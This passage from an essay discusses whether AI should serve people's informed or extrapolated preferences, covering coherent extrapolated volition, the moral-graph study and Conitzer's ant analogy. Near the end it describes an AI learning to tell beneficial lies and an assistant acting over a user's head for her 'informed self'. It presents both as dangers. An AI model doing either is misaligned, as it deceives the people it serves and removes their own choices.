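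Several critics reply that the woman doesn't need to imagine what being a mother would be like, because she could look at how people like her have fared. This is sensible advice for predicting her likely moods, but she was also asking whether good moods would make up for losing a life she values now.

Some changes of standard are more suspicious than others. A woman who learned to read at forty may care about new things, but she can also explain part of the benefit in terms her earlier self would have accepted. She can read her son's letters without asking a neighbour, and a shopkeeper can no longer cheat her over a bill. The vampires, by contrast, can only say that you have to try it. A convert's testimony is better evidence when her reasons make some sense to people who haven't converted.

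### Extrapolating what humanity wants

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea of an informed self to the whole human race. In his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up farther together. The AI would be guided by these wishes where they converge. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, call the proposal perhaps the most popular account among alignment researchers of what AI should optimise. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests it as a target for a project's second advanced AI, after a first one built only to carry out particular tasks.

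*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* includes a sketch of how this might work for one person:

1. The AI builds a model that accurately predicts the person's decisions.
2. It separates what she values for its own sake from what she believes about the world.
3. It replaces her beliefs with its own, more accurate ones.
4. It runs the model again and sees what the person would now choose.

If a man reaches for a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water, the model represents him as valuing water and believing the glass contains it. Once the AI corrects that belief, the modelled man leaves the glass alone. The method handles Lonnie's milk equally well, but it is much harder to apply to someone whose values have themselves adapted. If a woman has come to value obedience for its own sake, correcting her beliefs leaves that value in place. An AI that also modelled how she might grow and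 reflect could reach a different answer, but only by making further assumptions about how she should grow. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* therefore asks what would be a viable starting point for a model of someone's values, what rules should govern its development, and how anyone would decide.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) raises a similar objection to every view that defines what people should value by what an idealised self would value. He identifies three kinds of problem, which he labels circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. To illustrate them, here are four ways to inform the monk, with invented results.

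| How the monk becomes better informed | What he then recommends |
|---|---|
| He reads accurate accounts of all three lives | Stay in the monastery |
| He gardens for a year, then cooks for a year | Become a cook |
| He cooks for a year, then gardens for a year | Become a gardener |
| He argues with the abbot until neither has anything new to say | Stay in the monastery |

All four methods leave him knowing more than he does now. If we pick the one that makes him wisest, we rely on a view about what is wise, which the idealisation was supposed to provide. We could ask which method he would choose if better informed, but then we would have to pick a way of informing him about that choice. His present wants may not favour any of the four. Another problem is passivity, or treating one's values as something to wait for and receive from an ideal self. Carlsmith thinks people can't forever aim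 at the self they would become under ideal conditions, and must partly create themselves now.

He allows that it would not matter which reasonable way of informing people we used if they all led to the same advice, though this is a strong empirical assumption. It surely holds for the glass of bleach. Since Yudkowsky's AI is meant to act on wishes that converge, it could keep people from drinking bleach and leave the monk alone.

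It is unclear how much else people would agree on if they were better informed. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) recounts a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's arguments and stop trying to impose their moralities on each other. It treats the story as a clear statement of assumptions that usually stay hidden in alignment research, and presents the idea of a single extrapolated volition as not very useful. Even in the story, the two sides agree only to leave each other alone and don't come to want the same life.

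Klingefjord and colleagues also raise a practical objection, that an AI that infers our wishes by observing and simulating us treats us as black boxes. If it told Jayamma at the brick kiln that she would be content with her wage if she were better informed, she would have no way to check.

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues propose asking people directly about their values and recording the answers in what they call a moral graph. They tested the method on 500 Americans, chosen to be representative in age, sex and political affiliation. It worked as follows:

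1. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the rioters of January 6 used.
2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked the participant what she would pay attention to in answering. If she replied with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices she had made herself, or about somebody she admired.
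3. The chatbot summarised what mattered to her on a "values card". One card, titled "Informed Autonomy", became important in the results.
4. GPT-4 wrote short stories about imaginary people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.
5. If most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, for that kind of situation.

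The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other values that also score highly. If one participant thinks A is wiser than B, and another thinks C is wiser than A, the first judgement also counts indirectly in favour of C.

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop. Participants took a median of 15 minutes. After seeing one value that others judged wiser than theirs and one that others judged less wise, 89% said their own value had ended up in a fair position. About 70% said they had learnt something about other people's values.

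With this method, the view of the 20 experienced raters in the earlier example could win if the others read a story about the change and recognised it as an improvement. Klingefjord and colleagues looked for such an effect in the abortion question. In the 60 conversations where the participant said she had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of them. As more participants' judgements came in, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a simple vote count.

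The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value and about 13 conversations. It also doesn't show that the women had lived by both values and could compare them. Under the researchers' definition, one value is wiser than another for a person if, once she has learnt to choose by the first, she no longer needs the second. That sounds like Mill's requirement, but the voting didn't apply it, because participants judged changes in imaginary people. The researchers count it as a strength that participants could do this "without having lived through it themselves". Most of the voters were therefore like healthy people imagining dialysis.

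The researchers also had GPT-4 write each story so that the change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that its biases may have affected the votes. A story about a mother who learns to stop supervising her son's homework can sound wise, but so can one about a mother who learns that he needs her to supervise it. Researchers could show half the voters the opposite story and see whether they approve of that too. They could also ask voters which of the two values they have used in making choices, and draw a second graph from only those who have used both.

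Adaptation could enter earlier, during the interview. The chatbot asks about choices people have made, and someone who has had few choices may have learnt to attend mainly to avoiding trouble. If Jayamma described what guides her at work, her card might be about endurance. She could sincerely say that it expressed what she cared about, as nearly all the Americans said of theirs. Seeing somebody else's card might then persuade her that there was more to want, but only if the graph included people who had more choices.

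### Replacing preferences with another standard

Some researchers think AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all, informed or otherwise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes norms suited to each system's social role. A general-purpose assistant would aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, much as a doctor aims to meet the standards of medicine rather than prescribe whatever the patient asks for. This explains why an assistant shouldn't flatter a user who likes flattery. The people affected by a system would negotiate its norms. But women who expect little may ask for little in that negotiation too, and Sen's account of household bargaining suggests that they would get little as a result.

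*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to institutions. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, but a recommendation system measures this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. Edelman and colleagues object that preferences lump a person's values together with their addictions and passing fads. Economists have tried to remove these distortions, but they must first decide what counts as "full information", and preferences give no basis for that decision. Edelman and colleagues would replace preferences with "thick models of value", structured descriptions that also record why people value something. An assistant using one might discover that a user who asks about health cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible. They admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical.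 The paper isn't independent support for the moral graph, since all three of the graph's inventors co-wrote it.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose in *Positive Alignment* that AI should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Flourishing, as they define it, includes health, purpose, character and close relationships, in proportions that vary between people and cultures. They want users and communities to decide what flourishing means for them, with many centres of oversight rather than one.

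Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would leave less to users by setting a floor that no local preference can override. They say an AI should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, it could adapt to different views on matters such as family duty or economic growth. The argument for the floor, like Nussbaum's argument for her list, doesn't start from what people currently want.

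Part of their argument is about adaptation. They report that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable, and that 54% of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services. They call such preferences rational adaptations to bad institutions, and warn that an AI trained on them would help the institutions survive. Baber would point out that using connections isn't evidence of preferring the system. A man who needs a hospital bed may use his cousin's influence to get one and hate having to. The answers about bribery are better evidence, because people were saying what they thought was justifiable.

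The floor does little for someone whose own goals have shrunk, because Kazeev and Phan measure competence by the user's goal. If a man asks how to put up with a dull job, an answer that helps him do so can be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, even if he could easily have found a better job.

| Proposal | What replaces preferences | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* | Norms suited to the system's role | The people affected, by negotiation |
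| Edelman and colleagues | Structured models of values and norms | People and communities, in a format that researchers design |
| Laukkonen and colleagues | Flourishing | Users and communities |
| Kazeev and Phan | Competence, within limits of accuracy, honesty and law | Researchers and developers set the floor, which the public may challenge |

Developers already write standards like this. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says it matters whether users would endorse their reliance on the model on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to help users rather than flatter them. Edelman and colleagues class such documents as "values as text" and object that they leave the model to interpret vague words. "On reflection" is one such phrase. A programmer who lets a chatbot write her code would probably endorse that if she thought about it. The subscriber who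 missed GPT-4o's warmth might endorse her attachment before a month without the model but not afterwards, or the reverse. A model can't check this during a conversation, so it has to guess.

### Humans in the service of ants

Guessing what someone would want if better informed becomes harder as the gap between the adviser and the advised grows. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans whose purpose is to do what ants want, as an analogy for superintelligent AI serving us. The story consists of seven short memoirs by the humans, each describing a different arrangement.

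In the first case, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. Ants could want both done, but the humans never study disease, so they can only watch when an infection destroys the colonies. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the ants. In the fifth, the humans understand the fungus that is killing the ants but may take only actions that ants would recognise. They may turn an infected ant away from the nest, but not develop an antifungal drug.

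The last memoir is closest to the idea of an informed self. In it, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, the Council decides that ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster, and an engineer works on the spaceship.

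Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer. Ants that could understand space travel would be different creatures, and their wishes may have little to do with the ants in the nest. The council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure and minimise their pain, but that goal would reflect the humans' opinion of what is good for ants. Mill's human being is in the same position when she says what the pig would choose if it knew both sides.

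Treating the fungus is different because the ants already avoid death in whatever way ants can. The drug would serve that aim by means they don't understand, just as clear fluids serve Lonnie's wish to feel better. The humans could justify using the drug without a theory of what ants would want if better informed, but they would need such a theory to justify the spaceship, which serves nothing the ants were already trying to do.

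Unlike ants, people can also ask questions, learn, and try things for a week. Conitzer notes that many alignment researchers may be imagining an AI whose reasoning we could follow with effort and help. With such an AI, the council could explain the spaceship to us and ask whether we want it.

### Acting on what someone would want

In 1958 Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore what people say and bully them in the name of those selves. An AI company that trained its product to serve users' informed preferences would be making a similar claim about millions of people without ever asking most of them.

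Laukkonen and colleagues take this danger seriously, and distinguish guidance that a user has consented to from goals that experts impose on her. One person might authorise an assistant to hold her to her long-term aims, and another might choose one that just follows instructions. Letting people choose protects them better than a single standard for everyone. It protects them less if they have only known the assistant that follows instructions, because their choice of assistant then has the same weakness as the monk's choice of life.

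An assistant that does only what people ask also influences them. Jayamma's assistant would influence her even if it never mentioned a man's wage. Suggesting that she ask for a man's wage wouldn't restrict her, because she could ignore the suggestion or decide that a protest would get her fired. But contacting the kiln owner for her, because her informed self would want a higher wage, would take away her choice about whether to risk her job.

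Deception is harder to spot than interference. Kazeev and Phan point out that an AI trained only to produce good outcomes would learn to lie for people's benefit. For example, patients stick to a treatment better if someone overstates how well it works, and an entrepreneur may drop a hopeless plan sooner if an adviser leaves out the encouraging facts. Kazeev and Phan call such deception the mirror image of sycophancy and would forbid it however good the results. They argue that extrapolated volition gives less protection, because an AI might conclude that idealised humanity would approve of a kind lie.

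Another reason for honesty doesn't depend on their floor. An informed preference is a prediction about what someone would say if she knew more, and the best way to test it is to tell her. If an assistant explains to Lonnie that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse, he may ask for water. If he understands this and still wants the milk, his preference is now informed in this respect, and his answer is better evidence than anyone's prediction of it. When someone doesn't know what something is like, an explanation won't be enough, but the assistant can suggest trying it for a fortnight. Choices that can't be undone, such as having a child, don't allow such a trial, and an assistant that claimed to know which life someone would prefer would be claiming more than she could know herself.
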